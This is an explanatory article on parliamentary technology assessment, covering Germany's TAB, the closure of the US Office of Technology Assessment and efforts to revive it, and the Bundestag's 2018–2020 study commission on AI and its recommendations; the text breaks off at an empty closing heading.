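# Parliamentary technology assessment and its application to artificial intelligence

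## What is parliamentary technology assessment, and how does an assessment office work?

Technology assessment (TA) is the systematic study of a technology's possible consequences, intended and unintended, and the options for dealing with them. In parliamentary technology assessment, a legislature commissions the study and a body independent of government and industry carries it out. The field developed from the 1960s on. The US Congress set up the pioneering Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get advice free of lobbyists' influence, according to APuZ (2014), a German journal of political education. OTA has had no funding since 1995. Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, has had its own office, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), since 1990.

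Parliamentary technology assessment (TA) rests on the principle that a parliament should know a technology's likely consequences before making decisions about it, and should learn them from someone whom neither the ministries nor the developers control. Social Democratic members argued in a 2010 Bundestag motion that TA lets parliament make informed decisions before the "normative force of the factual" sets in, that is, before a technology is so entrenched that its mere existence settles the argument. In *Beratungskapazität Technikfolgenabschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag* (2002), the Bundestag's research committee recalled that parliament had introduced TA because all parliamentary groups felt short of balanced information and wanted a counterweight to the government's well-equipped advisers and to interest-led information from business and society.

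People have disagreed about how much technology assessment should focus on harms. The 1966 report by a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that probably coined the term called for an "early warning system" against harmful side effects, according to *Struktur und Organisation von TA-Institutionen im internationalen Vergleich*, a comparison by the Swiss assessment foundation TA-SWISS. In 2002, the Bundestag's committee expressly rejected early warning as the aim. It wanted opportunities and risks weighed together in order to shape the technology and the rules around it.

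Parliaments have other ways to learn about technology, the most familiar being the expert hearing. Under the Bundestag's rules of procedure, published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), a committee may question experts and interest representatives in public. A quarter of the lead committee's members can force a hearing on a bill, and the committee must then hear the people this minority names. Members hear a set of positions, many from people the parties picked, and have to reconcile them on their own. A TA study reconciles such positions for them over months or years, usually when no bill is pending.

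Technology assessment is much broader than product safety testing, which checks whether a product meets a standard. An assessment examines a whole class of technology, often before there is much to test, and also covers its legal, economic, social and ecological effects. Government advisory councils can do equally broad analysis, but they advise the executive, whose work parliament is responsible for checking. The most similar body is the study commission (Enquete-Kommission), a temporary Bundestag body of members of parliament and outside experts that examines one broad subject and reports with recommendations. The Bundestag used one for AI between 2018 and 2020, and had earlier used two to work out the design of its assessment office.

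### How the Bundestag got its office

The Bundestag took sixteen years to get from the first motion for a technology assessment office to a decision. In April 1973 the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), then in opposition, moved to create an "Office for Evaluation of Technological Development" at the Bundestag. Many members saw the year-old OTA as the model, according to TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag*. It makes sense that an opposition party went first, since ministries do not work for it. Other groups made their own proposals over the next decade, but none succeeded.

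On 14 March 1985 the Bundestag's parliamentary groups jointly set up a study commission on technology assessment. It began work in May, and *Die politische Relevanz der Technologiefolgenabschätzung* (Böhret and Franz, 1985) describes its task as improving the Bundestag's knowledge of the main lines of technical development. The commission proposed a permanent advisory body in 1986, but the electoral term ended without a decision. The next Bundestag appointed a new commission in 1987 and asked it to address criticism of that proposal and find a better model. The new commission presented three models in May 1989.

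The CDU/CSU and its liberal coalition partner, the FDP, wanted to separate the politics from the analysis. The existing research committee, under a longer name, would choose the topics and steer the work, and a scientific institution outside parliament would do the studies. According to the committee's 2002 review, this was meant to secure full access to the institution's scientific capacity and to keep staff appointments independent of the parties and of the Bundestag's own personnel procedures. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag* (2025), a chapter of its data handbook, lists administrative flexibility as another aim.

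The Social Democrats (SPD) proposed a scientific unit of about 15 people inside the Bundestag, with its own committee and a board of trustees. Judging by this structure, the SPD wanted parliament to have its own expertise close at hand. The Greens wanted a foundation run jointly by members of parliament and outside experts, with an institute attached, plus a permanent unit under the Bundestag's presidium to commission studies from it. People outside parliament would have helped run the whole organization, whereas the other designs used them mainly to answer questions.

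The coalition passed its own design on 16 November 1989. In the report behind that vote, the research committee acknowledged that hearings, study commissions and the Bundestag's research service had basically proved their worth, but argued that "the increasing pace of technological change" called for continuously available advice.

On 29 August 1990 the Bundestag signed a contract with the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre for a three-year trial, and TAB opened. The centre's department for systems analysis, since renamed the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), took on the work. The centre later merged with the city's university to form the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). On 4 March 1993 the Bundestag made the arrangement permanent, this time with agreement across the parliamentary groups. Karlsruhe has kept the contract through every renewal since, most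 recently after a call for tenders in 2023. The present term runs to 31 August 2028, and two partner institutes in Berlin contribute in certain areas.

TAB's independence covers its findings but not its agenda. KIT appoints the head in consultation with the committee; Armin Grunwald, who also leads ITAS, has held the post since 2002. According to TAB's *About us* page, neither KIT nor the Bundestag may instruct the head or the staff in their work for parliament. But the committee decides what TAB studies, accepts or declines the finished reports, approves the annual budget plan and chooses the operator every five years.

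### One round of studies, from proposal to printed paper

The work programme for 2026/27 illustrates the procedure. Karl Lauterbach, who chairs what is now the Committee on Research, Technology, Space and Technology Assessment, opened the search for topics in spring 2026. TAB reported on 1 July that about 50 proposals had come in from all the parliamentary groups and the specialist committees. An individual member cannot propose a study. The committee reasoned in 2002 that a long and expensive investigation needs more than one person to support it throughout.

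TAB writes a statement on every proposal, covering whether research can answer the question and what aims, contents and methods a project would have. The rapporteur group, made up of one committee member from each parliamentary group, then reviews the list with TAB and selects proposals by consensus. The committee's formal threshold is lower. According to the 2012 German entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a proposal passes unless a third of the committee's members oppose it.

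On 24 June 2026 the committee adopted three full TA projects and nine studies in the shorter TA-Kompakt format, which TAB will complete by the end of 2027. Six other proposals will become topic briefs. Roughly one proposal in four led to a study and one in eight to a brief. The subjects range from antibiotic resistance and deep geothermal energy to AI agents. Demand has long exceeded capacity. The 2012 entry mentions close to 70 suggestions for 12 places, and the 2024 selection also ended with 12 topics.

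A TAB team starts each study by reviewing the literature and interviewing experts, partly to find out where scientists disagree and what the various interest groups want. It then proposes reports by outside experts on the central questions, and the rapporteurs decide whether to commission them. TAB was already preparing the calls for tenders for the new programme in July 2026. The team evaluates the experts' reports, discusses interim results at workshops in the Bundestag, often with companies, authorities or civil society groups, and writes the final report itself.

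The report then goes back to the rapporteur group, which comments on it and recommends to the committee whether to accept it. According to the committee, the criteria are whether the study covers the subjects agreed at the outset and whether other committees can use its findings and options. Members also consult whoever proposed the topic. Once the committee accepts the report, the Bundestag publishes it as a printed paper (Drucksache), in the same numbered series as bills and motions, so committees can take it up as an item of business. Committees other than the research committee also do this. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's handbook, the economic affairs committee took the lead on ten TAB reports between 2010 and 2016, and the research committee on eight.

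All of this stops when the members are away. After the early election of 2025, the rapporteur group did not resume its monthly meetings until September, according to TAB's activity report (2026). The group used its first sessions for other business before turning to several reports that were ready for acceptance.

### Options, and the price of consensus

TAB's reports set out options and leave the choice open. In its current project on offshore wind farms and marine life, for example, researchers can estimate how much harm different ways of building would do, but deciding how much harm to accept for a given amount of electricity is a value judgement that voters elect members of parliament to make. TAB must disclose and justify the assumptions and value judgements in its own analysis, so that readers with other values can see where those values would change the result. Leaving the choice open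 also has a tactical purpose, because an office that told parliament what to do would soon be seen as an ally of whichever side liked the answer.

Consensus protects the office in the same way. Kai Gehring, a former chair of the committee, pointed out that all parliamentary groups jointly commission and adopt the reports, so debate can start from "a common factual basis". Parties that have adopted the same report can spend more time debating how to respond to its findings and less time debating which experts to believe.

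The drawbacks are harder to see. A group can resist a topic it finds awkward before anyone has studied it, and the published work programme lists only the topics that were accepted. Agreement also takes time, as the months after the 2025 election showed. A report without a recommendation is easy to praise and then put aside. Observers cited by TA-SWISS thought that not making recommendations had made OTA harder to defend when Congress was looking for cuts.

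It is difficult to establish whether the reports change laws because, according to the German entry at EPTA, bills never name the sources that inspired them and TA is one voice among many. The entry instead cites praise from members, a growing number of committees with TAB reports on their agenda, and the queue of proposals. This is decent evidence that parliament values the office, but it does not show that the office has altered a decision. Some of the traceable influence is through the ministries. For example, TAB's work on recycled materials fed into the interministerial talks on Germany's circular economy strategy.

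### Formats and output

TAB works in three main formats. A full TA project is a broad, multi-phase study of a complex subject. A TA-Kompakt study examines a narrower question in less depth, when parliament needs an answer soon. A topic brief gives a first overview of a topic that is just emerging. The briefs are based on horizon scanning, the continuous monitoring for new technologies that TAB has run since 2013.

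| Format | Scope | Completed in 2024–25 | Adopted in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TA project | Broad analysis across disciplines | 8 | 3 |
| TA-Kompakt study | Narrower question, reduced depth | 6 | 9 |
| Topic brief | About ten pages on an emerging trend | 18 | 6 |

Work in one format can lead to work in another. Rare earths, for example, were the subject of a topic brief and then of a newly commissioned TA-Kompakt study within the same two-year period. TAB usually leaves choices open, but it can still reach blunt findings, even in the shorter format. The first TA-Kompakt study, published in January 2025, concluded that no relevant contribution from nuclear fusion to Germany's energy transition or climate targets was in sight.

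In the same two years TAB also published nine working reports with detailed results, seven four-page summaries, and six foresight reports on infrastructure such as energy, water and health. TAB is small for an office that publishes this much. TA-SWISS put its staff at 14, with another eleven people at the partner institutes, and its budget at €2.6 million in 2018. The new programme has three short TA-Kompakt studies for every full project.

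### Offices in other countries

TAB is a founding member of the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which began in 1990 on the initiative of Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. EPTA had 12 full and 11 associate members at the end of 2019, and 26 member institutions by February 2025, according to TAB's *Technikfolgen abschätzen für Parlament und Gesellschaft* (2025). Members hold an annual conference and publish joint reports, but they differ considerably in who carries out assessments. In France, politicians do the work themselves through an office of 18 deputies and 18 senators, one of whom leads each inquiry. Germany and Britain divide the work between parliament and scientific staff. Austria's institute belongs to the Academy of Sciences and picks its own topics, while the Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss offices also involve public administration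 and civil society. The Danish Board of Technology developed the consensus conference, a procedure for involving ordinary citizens in decisions about technology, and other countries copied it. In 2012 the board became a foundation, lost its close tie to parliament and went from full to associate membership of EPTA.

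## Why did the US Congress close its assessment office, and could it return?

In the 1960s the US Congress depended largely on the president's experts to judge the president's technology programmes. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees took advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service history. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said the same year that members had to "take a great deal on faith". In the 1972 House debate on creating OTA, Charles Mosher called Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' expertise. Distrust of Richard Nixon's presidency probably increased support for the idea. Some members objected that existing congressional agencies could do the work more cheaply, an argument made again in 1995.

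In the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, Congress asked the new office for "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. OTA was to trace causes and effects where it could, look for other methods or programmes that might reach the same goal, compare their impacts, and identify where more research was needed. Federal agencies had to give it information on request.

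### How OTA worked

A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party in each chamber, set OTA's policies and appointed its director, who sat on the board without a vote. The chair alternated between the two chambers. An advisory council of ten members of the public and the heads of two other congressional agencies reviewed OTA's work when the board asked. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a full assessment, but a chair could do so on behalf of the committee's senior minority member.

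*Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes how the office carried out its studies. A small project team contracted out large parts of each study to universities and companies, and convened a panel of 12 to 20 people, including scientists, engineers and representatives of labour, industry and consumer groups. The panel usually met three times to criticize the work, and up to 100 outside reviewers might also comment. The team wrote the report and decided which criticisms to accept, so the panellists did not have to agree with each other.

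Like the German office's reports today, OTA's reports set out options without recommending one. The National Academies, the chartered scientific bodies that also advise Congress, generally bring experts together to agree on a recommendation. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University argued in 2006 that many members of Congress do not want anyone to tell them what to do, and would rather have a trustworthy account of the pros and cons.

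OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings. A 1985 report on information technology research included case studies of AI, computer architecture, fibre optics and software engineering. In fiscal 1995, its last full year, OTA had a budget of $21.3 million, or $33.4 million in 2019 dollars. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143. Its reported workforce, which probably included contractors, was 197 in fiscal 1994, roughly eight times that of the German office and its partner institutes.

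### The missile defence paper

The office struggled at first. Marjorie Holt, a Republican, resigned from the board in 1977, complaining that the Democratic senator Edward Kennedy dominated OTA. Erica Goldman recounts in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board then stopped taking part in hiring and choosing panels, and John Gibbons, director from 1979, tried to keep OTA out of partisan fights.

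A background paper on missile defence tested this in 1984. OTA had commissioned it from Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, to assess whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could protect the country from nuclear missiles, as President Reagan hoped. While Carter was working on it, a Republican and a Democratic senator asked OTA to publish it before a hearing in April. *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984) concluded that the prospect was so remote that it "should not serve as the basis of public expectation ...".

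On 4 June the deputy secretary of defense asked OTA to withdraw the paper because of alleged errors. Gibbons sent it, with the Pentagon's criticisms, to three reviewers: the physicist Charles Townes, a retired air force general and a former Pentagon undersecretary. All three advised against withdrawing it, and OTA refused the request.

Warner objected that all three reviewers were unsympathetic to strategic defence. Townes had opposed Reagan's programme in public, which made him a poor choice of referee. The board had also never reviewed the paper. The paper cost $29,700, just below the $30,000 at which the director needed the board's approval, and background papers could be published without its consent. Many readers still took the paper for OTA's official view. These are fair complaints about procedure, but Carter's technical judgement held up. Reagan's programme ended in 1993 without deploying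 a beam weapon in space.

The episode helped OTA's reputation with some people and damaged it with others. Goldman treats it as the moment OTA proved its independence and cites a 1988 Associated Press headline that called the office a "nonpartisan player". That year, the Republican senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted".

### The charges against OTA

The best-supported criticism of OTA is that it was too slow. A full assessment took one to two years and cost about $500,000 on average in the early 1980s. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision, and OTA's supporters made the same complaint. OTA also helped in quicker ways, such as briefings, testimony and memoranda, and under its first director members had complained that it produced too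 many short analyses. But these did not meet the needs of a committee that had to have the full study before a vote.

The claim that OTA duplicated other agencies' work was central to the 1995 debate, but it is the weakest of the charges. Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, said that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office) could "do the same thing as OTA". But the Research Service mostly answers members' questions within hours, days or weeks, and GAO was mainly an auditor. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002, seven years after OTA closed, and it had published only 16 by April 2020, whereas OTA had completed 15 to 20 a year.

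Accusations of bias are harder to settle. The journalist Donald Lambro wrote in 1980 that OTA's studies followed Kennedy's interests and views. Warner found that critics of strategic defence outnumbered sympathizers by about four to one on the panel for OTA's next missile defence study. But Warner also judged OTA's quality control overall to be as careful as that of its sister agencies, and proposed reforming the office rather than closing it. The evidence of bias comes mostly from missile defence, where scientific opinion and party politics were hard to separate. Peha pointed to a structural reason for the suspicion: Democrats had dominated Congress for most of OTA's life, and a minority party will tend to distrust an office that does studies for the majority's committee chairs.

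Richard Sclove raised a more basic objection in a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. Any assessment involves value judgements about what to study and which effects matter, and he thought OTA's reports sometimes hid these behind an appearance of objectivity. A board split evenly between the parties does not solve this, since both may overlook the same things. He proposed involving ordinary citizens, as some European offices do.

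Critics also said that OTA served only a few members, mainly those on its board. The rules partly support this criticism, since an ordinary member could ask for a briefing or a background paper but not for a full assessment.

### Too little demand, or too many enemies?

Goldman argues that OTA closed because of this last weakness, as too few members ever used it. The argument draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who found that advice shapes decisions only when it is credible, legitimate and salient (relevant to what the decision-maker needs at the time). They also found that efforts to improve one of these qualities usually harm the others. In Goldman's view, OTA was credible and legitimate but never salient. Its large panels and long reviews made its reports trustworthy, but would also have delayed them.

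Some evidence for this comes from OTA's own time. Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator who oversaw its budget, reported in 1979 that colleagues thought most of its studies ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust". A Senate aide told Warner that OTA was continually "lobbying" legislators to request analyses. An advisory office has to find out what its clients need, so this could have been ordinary good service, but it does not suggest a long queue of requests. The restriction on who could request studies is only a partial explanation, because the Bundestag does not let individual members propose them either, and its office still receives far more proposals than it can take on.

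Other writers blame the Republicans who won control of Congress in 1994. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) describes OTA as a nonideological success that House Speaker Newt Gingrich shut because it infuriated conservatives. Republicans were also looking for things to cut. Packard called the closure "legislative rightsizing", and in 1995 Congress also defunded the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that advises on government procedure.

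Not all Republicans were hostile to OTA, though. Packard admitted that it had "done a good job". Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative, supported an amendment by a fellow Republican, Amo Houghton, to move OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service with about a third less money. The Congressional Research Service history states that this amendment failed. But it also quotes the Senate Appropriations Committee's 1995 report, according to which the House had adopted such a transfer and the senators rejected it as harmful to the Research Service. The committee's report is the better evidence because it was written at the time, and it means that the House was willing to preserve some of OTA's work and that the plan failed in the Senate.

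Congress was looking for an agency to close in 1995 because Republicans wanted to cut spending. It chose OTA, and kept GAO and the Research Service, partly because demand for OTA's work was weak. If more members had relied on OTA, they might have saved it, even from a hostile leadership.

### What GAO took over

Congress used the National Academies more for a short time after the closure, then turned to GAO. In 2001 it told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. GAO took advice from 35 outside experts and published a study of biometric technologies for border security in November 2002. The House rejected a proposal to give GAO $30 million for an assessment centre in fiscal 2005. From fiscal 2008 GAO had $2.5 million a year for technology assessments.

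In January 2019, after a push from Congress, GAO announced a dedicated team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. GAO planned to expand the team from 49 people to as many as 140. Technology assessment is only part of the team's job, which also includes auditing federal science programmes and advising on engineering costs.

GAO has assessed AI several times. A 2018 report covered AI in cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services, and three later reports covered its use in medicine, from drug development to diagnosis. A 2025 assessment of generative AI found that companies generally disclose little about its energy and water use. In that report, GAO came close to OTA's approach by setting out policy options, including leaving things as they are. This partly answers an older criticism by the American Action Forum, a policy group, that GAO's reports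 contained few options.

GAO's other work has made it a political target. In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted 6–4 to cut its budget by 48 percent, from $811.9 million to $415 million, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget*. Democrats on the panel attributed the cut to White House anger over GAO's investigations into whether the administration may withhold money Congress has approved. But Senate appropriators kept the budget unchanged in their version of the bill, as reported in Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025), and the final act of November 2025 gave GAO the full $811.9 million.

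House appropriators tried again in May 2026 with a bill that would cut GAO's budget by 24.6 percent, to $611.9 million for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). By November another bill would have raised the budget by nearly 6 percent, about what GAO had requested, as Heller (2026) reported in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*. None of these disputes concerned technology assessment, but the assessment team depends on the same budget.

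### The attempts to bring OTA back

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen OTA by appropriating money and appointing a new board. It revived the Administrative Conference in a similar way in 2009, with $1.5 million. House Democrats tried to do the same for OTA in 2019 by proposing $6 million, as Cahlink (2019) described in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*. The House approved the money, but the final budget left it out.

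Other members have tried to change the agency's design. A bill from the 2019–2020 Congress would have renamed it the Congressional Office of Technology, required faster assessments and let any member request one, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. A 2022 version had 32 sponsors, all Democrats, and died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022). In 2023 a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced another, which also failed to advance.

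The latest attempt is H.R. 10946, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced it on 29 October 2026 with three other Democrats, Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, outlines the main provisions:

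- The office would have to answer questions within two weeks.
- Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups, for up to a year.
- It would coordinate with GAO and the Research Service to avoid duplicating their work.

The bill does not specify a funding amount. The most recent request was for $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget even before accounting for inflation since 2019. When Will reported on the bill on 2 November, it had only been introduced. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

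Supporters make much the same argument as Bartlett did in 1963, with AI companies in place of federal agencies. Kate Kohn, in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), notes that AI lobbyists are offering draft bills to a Congress short of technical knowledge. In Rep. Don Beyer's press release *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Casten says he feels able to judge energy technologies but claims no such expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives. The federation keeps OTA's archive and has endorsed the bill, so it is not neutral. Unless the office has strict rules on conflicts of interest, staff on leave from industry could bring in some of the influence it is meant to counter.

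The case against a separate office is stronger than it was in 1995 because GAO now carries out technology assessments. The National Academy of Public Administration, which studied the question for Congress in 2019, recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service and adding a small office under a science adviser. It did not evaluate reviving OTA. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, later testified that Congress had for 25 years chosen not to revive OTA, and questioned whether a revived office could keep its support.

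The academy also found that Congress had become less able to use advice. Committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and the number of hearings fell by 63 percent between the Congress of 1979–80 and that of 2015–16. A new office would produce more reports, but fewer people would have time to read them. A bigger GAO team would face the same problem. Hiring technical staff for the committees would address it more directly.

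There are still reasons to want a separate office. GAO's culture centres on audits and investigations, and as of 2020 it had no statutory authority for technology assessment, only instructions in committee reports. Fights over its budget are another risk. *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, from Harvard's Ash Center, favours both a stronger GAO team and a new OTA, each with its own specialities. A small office could then handle quick questions while GAO carried out longer studies, but Congress would have to pay for both. H.R. 10946 leaves funding to the appropriations committees, and the House committee voted in May 2026 to cut GAO's budget by a quarter.

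## What did the Bundestag's study commission on AI do, and what came of it?

In June 2018 the Bundestag set up a study commission on AI, even though it already had TAB. Unlike TAB's studies, a study commission's report is the joint work of members of parliament and experts the parties name, and the experts also vote. The report recommends what to do. The commission ends when it delivers the report, so no staff remain to update the findings or remind the government of them.

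The CDU/CSU, SPD, FDP and Left Party jointly set up the commission on 28 June 2018, according to the SPD-Fraktion's press release *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018). The Greens and the far-right AfD were not sponsors but also had seats, as Andreas Steier, a CDU member of the commission, notes that all the parliamentary groups took part. According to the Bundestag's English summary of the final report (2020), the commission was to reach a common understanding of the technology, investigate its present and future effects on different areas of society, and develop recommendations for lawmakers.

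The commission had 38 members, 19 from parliament and 19 experts. They split into six project groups, each of which reviewed the current state of one field, often with practical examples, and drafted recommendations for it. The whole commission then wrote a general part on subjects that affected every field, such as data, law and ethics.

| Project group | What it covered | One of its recommendations |
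|---|---|---|
| Economy | Start-ups, smaller firms, corporations | Fund "moonshot" projects that benefit society |
| State | Administration, smart cities, security | Classify the risk of every machine-learning system the state uses |
| Health | Diagnosis, treatment, nursing | Raise IT investment to the 4 percent usual in comparable countries |
| Work, education, research | Jobs, training, schools, universities | Involve employees from the moment a company sets a system's aims |
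| Mobility | Road, rail, air and water transport | Link transport planning, research and law more closely |
| Media | News, entertainment, platforms | Limit the personal data used in political advertising |

Schröder and Röspel (2020), who compiled extracts from the report for trade unionists, count 94 meetings of the commission and its groups. Lothar Schröder sat on the commission as an expert from the services union ver.di, and René Röspel was the SPD's lead member and chaired the group on work. When the pandemic began, the groups moved to video conferences, and the commission cancelled its planned focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland. The final report, Bundestag paper 19/23700, came out on 28 October 2020 and runs to about 800 pages.

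### What the commission recommended

The commission described AI systems as hardware or software, designed by people, that solves complex problems by interacting with the digital or physical world. It avoided a fixed definition because its members found the term "AI" awkward and emotionally charged. It focused mainly on learning systems, which use data to train for a task and keep adjusting how they work. The commission considered only "weak" AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, and only systems that were already in use or seemed realistic within a few years.

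The commission's guiding idea was human-centred AI, which should serve people's well-being and dignity and preserve their control over their own lives. All sides could support this, partly because they could draw different conclusions from it. Businesses saw public trust as a selling point for "AI made in Europe", while the unions saw it as a reason to give employees more say.

Existing law already applies to AI, so the commission wanted to add AI-specific requirements to the rules of each sector where AI creates extra risks, and to leave most supervision to the authorities that already know the sector. It wanted Germany to work for uniform EU rules that apply only to high-risk uses, with stricter transparency requirements where a mistake would do more harm. It saw no urgent need for new liability rules.

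The commission ruled out neural networks for discretionary decisions in public administration for the time being. Germany's constitution lets people challenge acts of the state in court, and a court can review a discretionary decision only if it knows the reasons for it, which neural networks could not provide. Officials could still consult a system, but if they almost always followed its recommendations, the system would in effect be deciding, and parliament might have to authorize its use by law. Nobody knew how often officials overruled such recommendations, so the commission called for studies.

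The commission recommended that companies share data voluntarily through trusted intermediaries and that the government open up more of its own data. It wanted patients to be able to release their health data for research in stages and to withdraw consent later. It also wanted to keep the balance between privacy and innovation in the EU's data protection regulation, but to clarify how the rules apply to AI. It wanted Germany and its European partners to invest "far more resources" in research and to offer scientists better pay and conditions. The Bundestag's summary gives no figure for this investment.

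The commission made more detailed recommendations on work. German works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, have a say when an employer introduces equipment meant to monitor staff. The commission argued that this right dated from a time when machines stayed the same for years after installation. Because learning systems keep changing, it said, employees' representatives should have a say in their aims, configuration, operation and later development, whether or not the systems use personal data. The representatives should also have easy access to outside experts, paid for by the employer or the state. In a 2019 survey by the union ver.di that the commission cited, only 9 percent of employee representatives said they were fully involved in planning AI at their company, and 23 percent said they were partly involved.

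These proposals reflect the work group's view that Parliament should set the basic conditions and help others work out the details, among them works councils, unions, standards bodies and workplace safety authorities. According to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020), a summary of the group's provisional results, AI's development and uses are "too fast and too varied" for detailed rules. A works agreement is easier to revise than a statute. But the approach depends on these bodies having enough expertise and power, and the survey suggests that most works councils had little. The commission also heard from a German works council member at Amazon, whose testimony illustrated how weak a local body is when a global company designs the system.

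### Where the members split

The commission's report contains 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them, whereas TAB's reports go through parliament by consensus. A party that lost a vote in the commission could publish its own view in the same volume. This made the report easier to finish, but it also made it harder to tell what parliament as a whole wanted.

The commission's experts often sided with a party but did not always follow it. Six experts joined eight members of parliament from the CDU/CSU, the larger partner in the governing coalition, in dissenting from the summary's chapter on data and the related legal recommendations. Only four of the six signed the CDU/CSU's second dissent, from the chapter on people and society and the media group's recommendations on markets, which included a digital tax on the AI-based services of online platforms. Alexander Filipović, a media ethicist,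 was one of the two who did not sign.

The Left Party dissented from the chapter on business and work. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019) records an earlier disagreement in the economy group, where a minority thought the state should fund only AI that serves the common good. Members also disagreed about a levy on companies' value added to help pay for social insurance. The state group agreed that countries should outlaw lethal autonomous weapons but disagreed on whether negotiations should aim for a ban. The final summary does call for a worldwide ban, by a route that as many states as possible can support.

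The dispute that mattered most for later law was over risk classes. The government's Data Ethics Commission, a separate body of experts, had recommended sorting AI systems into general risk classes in advance. The study commission could not agree on doing this for the whole economy, although its group on the state wanted such a classification for the government's own learning systems.

### What the report foresaw and what it missed

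Several of the commission's concerns have become more pressing since 2020. The group on media examined deepfakes, automated journalism and social bots. The group on work warned that AI might affect office work that earlier automation had largely spared, such as call centres and credit assessment. The commission cited an estimate that training one very large neural network could cause over 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, and recommended disclosure of AI's electricity use. Five years later, GAO found that companies still disclosed little about it.

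The commission was less good at judging the speed and direction of the technology. In the extracts that Schröder and Röspel published, it described AI as nowhere near human abilities and considered it "very unlikely" that this would change in the short or medium term. The economy group imagined smooth simultaneous translation as a possible moonshot for 2030. AI was already able to do much of this years earlier, as a by-product of models that also write, program and answer questions.

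The Bundestag's summary does not mention large language models, general-purpose systems or autonomous software agents. The 800-page report may touch on them, but the study commission did not count them among its main findings. Timing partly explains this, since OpenAI presented GPT-3 in mid-2020 and the last project groups had their provisional results ready by early September. But its predecessor, GPT-2, had made headlines in early 2019, when OpenAI held back the full model for fear of misuse. The European Commission also missed the significance of such models, and its first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models.

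The commission's design made the omission more likely. It had divided AI by field of use, so a system that could work in all six fields belonged to no group. It also restricted itself to weak AI that seemed realistic within a few years, which excluded the question of what would happen if progress were faster than expected.

The commission discussed loss of human control mainly in narrower forms. It wanted people to keep making personnel decisions, and it worried about officials deferring to machines. Schröder judged that it had accepted ver.di's demand that AI be demonstrably controllable at all times. But the summary calls AI systems "a powerful tool, but ultimately just a tool", and does not discuss whether a capable system might pursue aims its operators did not intend. When the commission dealt with machines acting on their own at high stakes, it looked at particular applications, such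 as autonomous weapons and self-driving cars.

### Reception

Bitkom (2020), the German digital industry's association, called the report a "mammoth work" and a lasting reference work. The praise for its breadth is fair, but Bitkom was not neutral, because Susanne Dehmel, one of its executives, sat on the commission as an expert and signed both CDU/CSU dissents.

Critics found the report vague. Vater and Geitz, in *Künstliche Intelligenz parlamentarisch (mit)gestalten* (2021), surveyed four decades of study commission reports on information technology and found that recent ones give parliament fewer concrete recommendations than earlier ones did. Schröder's own scorecard for the AI commission is consistent with this criticism. He rated 15 of 21 union demands as met, four as partly met and two as not met. The demands that were met include broad aims, such as ensuring that AI creates more jobs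 than it destroys. The two unmet demands were specific ones, for state-funded part-time work for people in training and for whistleblower protection. The demand for a legal right to lifelong training was only partly met. Members agreed more easily on broad aims than on specific entitlements.

The commission's treatment of media and democracy also drew criticism. Hoffmann (2020) wrote in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article in the weekly Jungle World, that the commission had found no convincing answers to the questions AI raises for journalism. The provisional results of the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Medien“* (2020) partly support this. They include making quality media easy to find online and improving people's skills with digital news, which are sensible aims but hardly specific to AI. The limit on political microtargeting was a firmer proposal. Democracy did not have its own project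 group.

Critics also complained that the commission met largely behind closed doors. It published the experts' presentations and summaries of the groups' work, and it took questions from the public during a livestream in September 2020. But it did not open its online platform for citizens until spring 2020, after the economy group had published its provisional results, which was too late for people to influence that group's work.

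### Effects on policy

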